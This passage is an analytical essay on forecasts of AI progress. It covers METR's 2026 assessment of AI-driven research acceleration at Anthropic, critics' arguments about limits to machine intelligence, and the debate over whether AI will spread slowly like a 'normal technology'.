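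Suppose AI's research effort is now a thousandth of humanity's. After one year of growth at that rate, it would be about 2.5% of the human total, after two years about 60%, and after three years about 14 times the total. AI would therefore contribute little to research until shortly before it did most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, where experiments are slow.

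The comparison behind the figure of 500 is not quite fair. It includes improvements in AI's chips and software but counts only the number of human researchers, whose computers and tools also improve every year. This hardly affects the conclusion. If AI's effort grew only fivefold a year, or 400%, it would still grow 100 times faster than human effort, which grows 4% a year.

A more serious objection is that the trends may not continue. They depend on each other, because investors who saw algorithmic progress slow down would probably spend less on chips. Many technologies also improve quickly and then level off, as the cost of reading a genome did. But growth of 4.5-fold a year from 2010 to 2025 is a several-billionfold increase, and a trend that has lasted that long could well last a few more years.

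The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI will match human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely heavily on benchmark scores to support this, but good scores don't guarantee that a model can do research. In 2025 critics could add that language models had not greatly accelerated any science. That objection no longer holds for mathematics after the proofs of 2026, but current models still struggle to choose questions and recognise important results. If these abilities lag behind, a 25-fold increase in AI labour will produce many more answers without a comparable increase in good questions.

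### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters had little independent evidence about AI's effect on AI research until late 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how observers disagreed about whether using AI in research would lead to rapid acceleration or was a mundane extension of existing software. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up the company's work, but that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. The company used that term to mean an AI that can design and develop its successor with no human help.

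In August 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR examine its research for eleven weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models.

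The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of their evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimates of how fast the score has risen since October 2025, compared with before, vary considerably:

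| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed almost twice as fast as before. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. METR allowed for this uncertainty in its overall judgment, which not everyone on the team shared, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

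METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the acceleration look larger.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. If the pace rose to 1.4, the figure for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3.

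Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure in particular. Anthropic also cancelled a planned review of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to care about the outcome.

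In August Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

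The result surprised even some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also thinks the measured pace is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February the speed-up of AI research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario's schedule.

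### How much faster do researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) gives a rough three-stage calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Cotra starts by noting that progress in AI comes from both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

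She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in software research. If that computing power is fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour every month. This brings her estimate of the present increase in labour to about tenfold.

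Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a more cautious estimate from an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

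Cotra sees her result as a sign that AI affects research more than most people realise. But if researchers work ten times faster and models improve only twice as fast, experiments and harder problems are already taking up most of the extra effort. To double the pace again, AI would have to increase productivity by a much larger factor than before.

### From faster research to superintelligence

METR's findings support the claim that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, but they don't show that the speed-up will compound. If Anthropic continues at twice its old pace, it will make six years' worth of progress in the next three years. If the pace doubles each year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old one, it will make 14 years' worth. These possibilities look much the same after a single year of measurements. Brinsa reports that data from newer, unreleased models make a lasting change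 more likely than a one-off jump, but a lasting change could still mean a constant pace of twice the old one.

There is some evidence that AI progress could compound. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each speedup leads to further speedups, reaches superintelligence within a year. Most outside forecasters expect it to take longer. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how carefully METR looked for them or how soon they might arise.

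People also still direct the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The loop in the equation above begins only when AI does essentially all the research. Until then, human attention limits how much AI labour a company can use well. A think-tank report, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but says people understand much less about how much acceleration it will cause.

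The restriction to well-specified tasks matters for two reasons. First, AI research includes choosing which problems to work on, and that is hard to specify. If people still make these choices while AI does the rest ever faster, the time people take to choose will eventually limit the pace of research. Second, a loop that raises benchmark scores could produce AI that is extraordinary at mathematics and programming but too weak elsewhere to count as superintelligence.

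Faster research could still remove this limitation. Finding a good way to train judgment is itself a research problem, and a company that does ten years' worth of research in one year has a better chance of solving it. This is the most plausible way for an explosion in coding and mathematics to lead to general superintelligence. It would work best for abilities that AI can practise in simulations or learn from existing records, and less well where feedback is slow, because even a very fast researcher has to wait years to learn whether a new way of teaching children succeeded.

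Repeated measurements would help settle whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, the next assessment of a leading company should find a pace clearly above 2, even without faster growth in computing power. If staff report ever larger gains in their own productivity while models keep improving at about the same pace, experiments or harder ideas are probably holding research back.

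## Are there limits that would stop machines from surpassing people in every domain?

Faster research would not help if something about intelligence itself kept machines from surpassing people. Critics have proposed several limits. Some would mean that AI could never surpass people in every domain, however long it improved, so the forecasts would be wrong about direction. Others would affect only what Williams calls speed and scale, so AI would still surpass people, but later or by less than forecasters expect.

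### Intelligence as many abilities

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence, and Kelly sees no reason why ranking people and machines should be easier.

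Ed Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy replied with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, and every professional is far better than Felten at all three, so we can say they are better without putting the skills on a common scale. A reader objected that we know the component skills of baseball but not those of intelligence. That makes it hard to confirm that a machine is ahead on every ability, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless.

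Kelly's stronger argument is that designs involve trade-offs. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to lose to a specialist at each task. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

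Arguments for such limits rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. But most possible problems contain no pattern. Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Exactly half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with tails, so if every sequence were equally likely, we could only guess the next flip. In the real world, heads would be much more likely.

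The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses coins to show how one method can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it adapts to a coin with any bias. People are more general still, because they also notice repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. A machine could be more general than people are.

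Trade-offs exist, but they mainly affect how machines compare with one another. A general-purpose AI could lose to the best chess program at chess and to AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes, and still beat every person at both. It can also have far more memory and energy than a brain, so it doesn't face the same trade-offs as a person. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that some models already send different inputs to different specialised parts, which gives one system many specialists.

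The same group argues that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, often called the best chess player in history, seems brilliant only because we compare him with other people, who are all bad at chess by computer standards. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made a similar case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He compared intelligence to physical fitness. An athlete can run, swim and climb, but would die at once on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest one.

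Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied to the claim that human intelligence isn't general by pointing out that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these. That is true, but it supports the view that machines could surpass people. If people are competent at only a small share of possible tasks, a machine has to outperform them only on those tasks. Chollet accepts that machines could have broader or stronger intelligence than ours, and LeCun and his co-authors want AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do.

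The argument from many abilities therefore suggests that a collection of systems is more likely than a single all-purpose superintelligence, and that machines will pass people at different times in different domains. It doesn't refute the forecasts' broader claim that machines will surpass people.

### Bodies, culture and unstated know-how

Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that people mostly cope with situations without following rules. A good cook can tell that a sauce is about to burn but couldn't write down exactly how. Dreyfus thought this know-how comes from having a body with needs and growing up in a culture. Programmers can't put this knowledge into a machine if people can't state it.

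The early programs did run into trouble of this kind, because they had to work out which of countless facts and possible actions mattered, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) estimates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Everyday life has no fixed list of moves, yet people usually see at once what is relevant.

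Dreyfus's main claims have had mixed success:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs made of explicit rules and facts will not grow into everyday understanding | Correct |
| Searching through moves cannot replace a chess master's sense of which moves matter | Wrong: Deep Blue won mainly by searching |
| A machine cannot handle ordinary language without a human-like body and needs | Wrong for written language |
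| Everyday physical skills will be very hard to automate | Correct so far |

The third result is the most important. In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that neural networks might avoid the trouble with rules, but doubted that networks without human needs and bodies would generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they can discuss almost anything. Heylighen explains that a model learns from billions of texts which continuations are plausible in a given context, so it doesn't have to search through all the irrelevant ones. Dreyfus was right that nobody could write the know-how down as rules, but people had unintentionally left much of it in their writing, and a machine could learn it from there.

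Chollet defended a later version of the argument in a 2017 essay. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its limbs, and said that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. MIRI replied that a child's brain depends on other people, just as its visual system depends on light, because both were always present while our ancestors evolved, and that an engineer could design a mind that needs neither. People learn Go from centuries of earlier games, but in three days, without studying any human games, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far better than any person.

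Go is an unusually favourable example, however. Its rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a workshop or raising a child.

Know-how that nobody has written down is still a real obstacle, and current models still struggle with Epoch AI's house style and with controlling a robot. But these are reasons to expect slow progress. Machines can have cameras, hands and years of practice, and Heylighen accepts that a robot body could in principle teach an AI what words refer to. He doubts that it would give the AI feelings, but that is a separate question. The argument from embodiment would rule out machines surpassing people in every domain only if some tasks required a living body, and language models have already disproved the most confident claim of that kind.

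### Can a machine learn to think like a person from data?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the most ambitious argument, because they present it as a mathematical proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine that thinks like a person is possible in principle. They deny that anyone could feasibly produce one by machine learning.

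Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias. She can also use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance:

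probability that A's choice is human-like ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to do better by a margin of ε(n). The margin can shrink as n grows, for example as 1/n², but not as fast as 1/2ⁿ. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

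van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this task is NP-hard. That means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The time Dr Ingenia needs would therefore soon become astronomical as situations grew more complex.

The proof connects her task to a puzzle already known to be hard. The puzzle supplies examples labelled 0 or 1 and guarantees that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the puzzle efficiently, which should be impossible.

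Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this step. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern, including patterns built to be as hard to find as possible. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, chess players make legal moves. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, so the puzzle's difficulty doesn't show that her task is just as hard.

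Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The rest of the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that machines can't feasibly learn to recognise those objects, but they learned to do it in 2012. The networks that succeeded had a design suited to images, and a suitable design can make a problem manageable even when a blind search would be hopeless.

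Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every procedure in their heads, since they have little working memory and need pen and paper for long procedures. One possible repair to the proof relies on that ability to show that human behaviour includes the hard patterns. If the examples include the written steps, the patterns become easier to learn. If the examples leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could succeed, so failure would not be evidence about intelligence.

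van Rooij and colleagues say that today's impressive systems don't contradict them, because their performance will not scale up to the full range of human situations. A theorem about the worst case can't tell us where the improvement would stop, though. Children also learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. They may manage it only because evolution gave them the right starting assumptions, but then the question is how hard it is to find such assumptions, and the proof doesn't address that.

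A repaired proof would only rule out copying human thought from examples of human behaviour. It wouldn't rule out a machine that surpasses people by practising, as AlphaGo Zero did, or one that thinks in an unfamiliar way. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be a serious objection to the direction of the forecasts, since most current systems start by learning from human text. As it stands, it gives little reason to doubt their direction or speed. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't shown AGI to be achievable.

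### Diminishing returns to reasoning

Heylighen argues that extra computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, but much less in open environments. Markets, ecosystems and the weather depend partly on chance and on facts that nobody has recorded. Crime statistics may show roughly where crime is likely, but no reasoner could use them to work out who will commit which crime and when. This limit differs from the worry that AI research will run out of easy improvements, because an AI could lack the information it needs however intelligent it was.

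Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Better reasoning can't overcome this limit, because the missing information isn't in the data.

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments, because the design would require new experiments.

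However, people face the same uncertainty and have to wait for the same experiments. AI could therefore surpass people even where both perform badly. A low limit on accuracy can also leave room for a large difference in results. If an event happens at random on 60% of days, the best possible forecaster predicts it every day and is right 60% of the time. Many people instead predict it on about 60% of days, which makes them right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A superintelligence could beat them by at most eight percentage points, but over 1,000 one-dollar bets at even odds, it would win $200 on average, while each of them would win $40.

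How far machines could surpass people depends on how close people are to the limit. Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't be at or near the maximum. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, himself a sceptic, describes the usual answer: a cheetah might once have seemed as fast as anything could be, but a motorcycle is faster, and evolution could never have produced one directly. Chess and Go players turned out to be far below the limits of their games. But we can infer little from that about forecasting elections or currencies, where experts could already be near the limit.

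Heylighen also expects less progress from training on human text, because AI has already absorbed most of what people have written. He thinks further knowledge will have to come from interacting with the world, and that people, AI and scientific instruments will gather it best by working together. That is plausible for now, but he gives no strong reason why AI couldn't eventually direct the instruments itself. He also accepts that neural networks may find patterns people have missed, such as molecular causes of cancer.

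This is a good argument against near-omniscient AI. It also counts against superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, since a machine can't *greatly* exceed people in a domain where little improvement on human performance is possible. It therefore limits how far machines could surpass people more than whether they could.

### Missing components

Newport wrote in September 2026 that we have no idea how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks many important innovations are still missing and larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that AI will find those innovations on its own as an old science-fiction idea.

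Newport doesn't name the missing innovations in that post, but other critics do. Goldfeder and colleagues think that AI needs a "world model", an internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which it can use to simulate the results of an action before choosing it. They also think that language models are unreliable over long tasks because errors accumulate. LeCun has put this in a formula. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and can't recover, its chance of completing n steps correctly is:

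(1 − e)ⁿ

If the model makes an error on one step in a thousand, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that nobody finds and fixes mistakes. Even with only one error per million lines, it gives a chance of about one in 24 million of writing all 17 million lines of the 2026 Riemann proof correctly at the first attempt. Claude didn't have to get every line right the first time, because a proof checker rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. The formula better describes open-ended work, where a model may not notice that it has gone wrong.

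AI has been getting better at long tasks at an increasing rate. Williams notes that the 50% time horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024, which raises the yearly growth from roughly threefold to at least eightfold.

Chollet's concern is whether machines can adapt to unfamiliar problems. The Decoder reports his view that making models larger has reached its limits, and that researchers are moving towards systems that can work out solutions to such problems. Scores on his own series of tests rose rapidly during 2026, which is evidence that these systems are arriving. But the tests may be too narrow to settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that benchmarks of this type may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

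The improvement doesn't refute Chollet or Newport, because companies changed more than the size of their models. They also added reinforcement learning and better software around the models, and these additions may have included some of the components that critics called missing. But the improvement does weaken the inference from "nobody knows how to build it" to "it is far away", because AI developers often train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do.

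The clearest remaining gap is learning from experience. A new employee keeps getting better at the job for months, but according to Heylighen, a language model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it can carry forward only a record of earlier text from its work. Patel (2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*) has argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

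Patel and Newport can therefore agree that something important is missing and still differ by decades on the date, because they disagree about how long it will take to find the missing parts and whether AI can help find them. Newport would be right about the direction of AI progress only if those parts couldn't exist, and he doesn't claim to know that. But if they take decades to find, forecasts of superintelligence before 2030 will have been far too optimistic about timing.

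## How far does greater intelligence help with social problems?

If AI developers find the missing components, they will have a very capable system, but people will still have to put it to work before it can shorten a hospital's waiting list or a court's backlog. Forecasters disagree about how long deployment will take and how much the system's intelligence will help once it is in use.

### From a capable system to a changed society

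The AI Futures Project expects a few organisations to matter most at the start. In the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, describes a path in which AI companies use their own systems to speed up research until they reach superintelligence. Politicians, officials and the armed forces also adopt AI early in this scenario. The superintelligence then helps remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Alexander grants that robots and factories face more barriers, but he expects AI to help there too.

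AI might also make its own adoption easier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the argument that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve installation problems. No earlier technology could do this; a steam engine, for example, couldn't redesign a factory to suit it.

Critics think this account skips the hardest steps. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a way to clear away the "dross and cruft" of human institutions. Much of what looks like cruft has a purpose. A hospital's rules determine who decides on a treatment, who pays for it and who is liable if it goes wrong, and a better diagnosis doesn't answer any of these questions.

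### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful general-purpose technologies have.

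They divide that spread into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk based on the essay, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation: products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliability, last-mile problems |
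| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks measure only the stage in the top row. A forecaster who predicts a changed economy from benchmark scores alone assumes that the other three stages will be quick.

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need to learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed walk-through of the essay, contrasts chess programs with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades because they had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could put more of them there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever AI has to learn from people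 and organisations, as in drug trials or economic policy, because societies won't allow anyone to run millions of experiments on something like a pension system.

Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He argues that self-driving cars took twenty years because the software learned so little from each mile, and that future AI may need far less data. He is right that nobody has shown the limit on learning from each example to be anywhere near human level. But learning more from each example doesn't make the feedback arrive sooner, and a government may wait decades to find out whether a pension reform worked.

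### Capability and reliability

A system can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 97% of them right. If the company can't tell which 30 are wrong, its staff have to check all 1,000, and the company may save little. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and they think it has been a major barrier to useful AI agents.

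One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Alexander objects that tools like Epic's were narrow statistical models from the 2010s. Hospitals had to buy them, install them and train staff to use them, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT and ask whether a treatment plan has any flaws. He is right that ChatGPT is easier to adopt, and this matters because it lets people bypass their institutions. But ease of adoption doesn't make AI reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a second opinion as a good use for an unreliable system because the doctor still makes the decision. An AI that decided alone would have to be much more reliable.

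According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, but medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. At that pace, even the excellent diagnostic results that Microsoft published in October might not affect most patients until around 2030.

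### Why electricity took forty years

Electricity is the standard example of a slow transformation. Dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, which retells the essay's account. *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of work by economic historian Paul David, reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s.

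Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because many of them only replaced their one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They kept the shafts and belts that carried power from the engine to every machine. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. To do so, they had to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers.

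Another reason steam's gains came slowly is that steam-powered industries at first made up a small part of Britain's economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that this delayed the gains until after 1830 (cited in IMF 2025). An industry that accounts for 5% of output and raises its productivity by 10% a year adds only half a percentage point to national growth.

Unlike electricity, AI doesn't require anyone to wire a house, and a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept this and think it explains why AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies. But they expect rapid distribution to speed up adoption as a whole only slightly, because firms still have to reorganise their work, as factories did for electric motors.

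### How fast is AI spreading?

The two camps disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI today. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people take as proof of unusually rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on what people do with a technology and for how long, not just on whether they have access to it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

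An older survey shows how much the choice of measure matters. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it, so the overall gain was small mainly because people used AI so little. Usage has grown a great deal since, so these figures don't reflect its present level.

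The oddest disagreement is about how many doctors use AI. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees among colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The samples probably differ, and "clinical decisions" may include tasks as minor as checking a dose. People could still cite the first figure to argue that AI has transformed medicine, or the second to argue that it hasn't.

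Alexander's claim that the most aggressive adopters set the pace is a better argument than the usage figures. If he is right, it hardly matters that some hospitals and archives resist. The argument works where one person or firm can adopt AI alone and outcompete the others, as a programmer can. It works less well where the benefit requires a collective decision. For example, a judge who is keen to let AI decide cases can't do so unless the law changes.

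AI has not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole, which is consistent with slow diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that it is also consistent with the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first bear the costs of reorganising and benefit only later. The aggregate figures aren't yet enough to tell which is happening.

### Intelligence and power

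Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence is what matters most about AI. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and larger organisations.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, draws a similar distinction. He starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Few people picture a politician when they imagine superintelligence, so the definition must include something besides intellect.

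*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that the tools themselves came from intelligence. Powerful people can't make themselves much more intelligent, but they hire physicists, and an AI could also hire people and other AIs. The paper treats intelligence as necessary but not sufficient for power. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. The two sides disagree about how readily people will let AI turn its intelligence into power, for example by giving it money and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have good reasons to keep control, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, while the paper argues that companies in a race will accept those mistakes.

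The essay also makes Kelly's objection that intelligence can't be measured on one scale. Alexander answers, much as Felten did, that a jumbo jet is larger than a person even though size has several dimensions too. His answer doesn't affect the point about power, because a city's transport planners may understand traffic much better than its council does and still need the council's votes.

### Would self-improving AI change the argument?

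Narayanan and Kapoor at first presented their argument as holding even if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve self-improvement.

By July 2026 the concession had become part of the main claim. Narayanan told the International Conference on Machine Learning that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through self-improvement, according to his summary in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His outline of the talk, also published by Princeton, includes a section on why he is "not losing sleep" over that possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June that AI won't replace software engineers and in August that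 AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to their *at a glance*.

The argument that outside limits slow the effects of AI is partly right. An AI that redesigns itself every week still can't make a five-year drug trial finish in a month. But if it became very good at predicting how drugs behave, regulators might ask for shorter trials, and if it ran a company better than any manager, rival companies would have to do the same. Enough improvement in AI can therefore loosen some outside limits, but nobody knows how many.

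*AI is Not Normal Technology* separately objects that slow institutions tell us about institutions and not about the technology. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It focuses more on whether AI will eventually change human life more than any earlier technology did, which could happen gradually. This objection doesn't refute the claim about timing, so anyone judging whether forecasts for the next few years are too optimistic still needs to know about the institutions.

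### Can AI predict political events better than people?

Governments depend on predicting how voters, markets or a foreign government will react. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think much of the error comes from chance and can't be eliminated, and that the best human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible.

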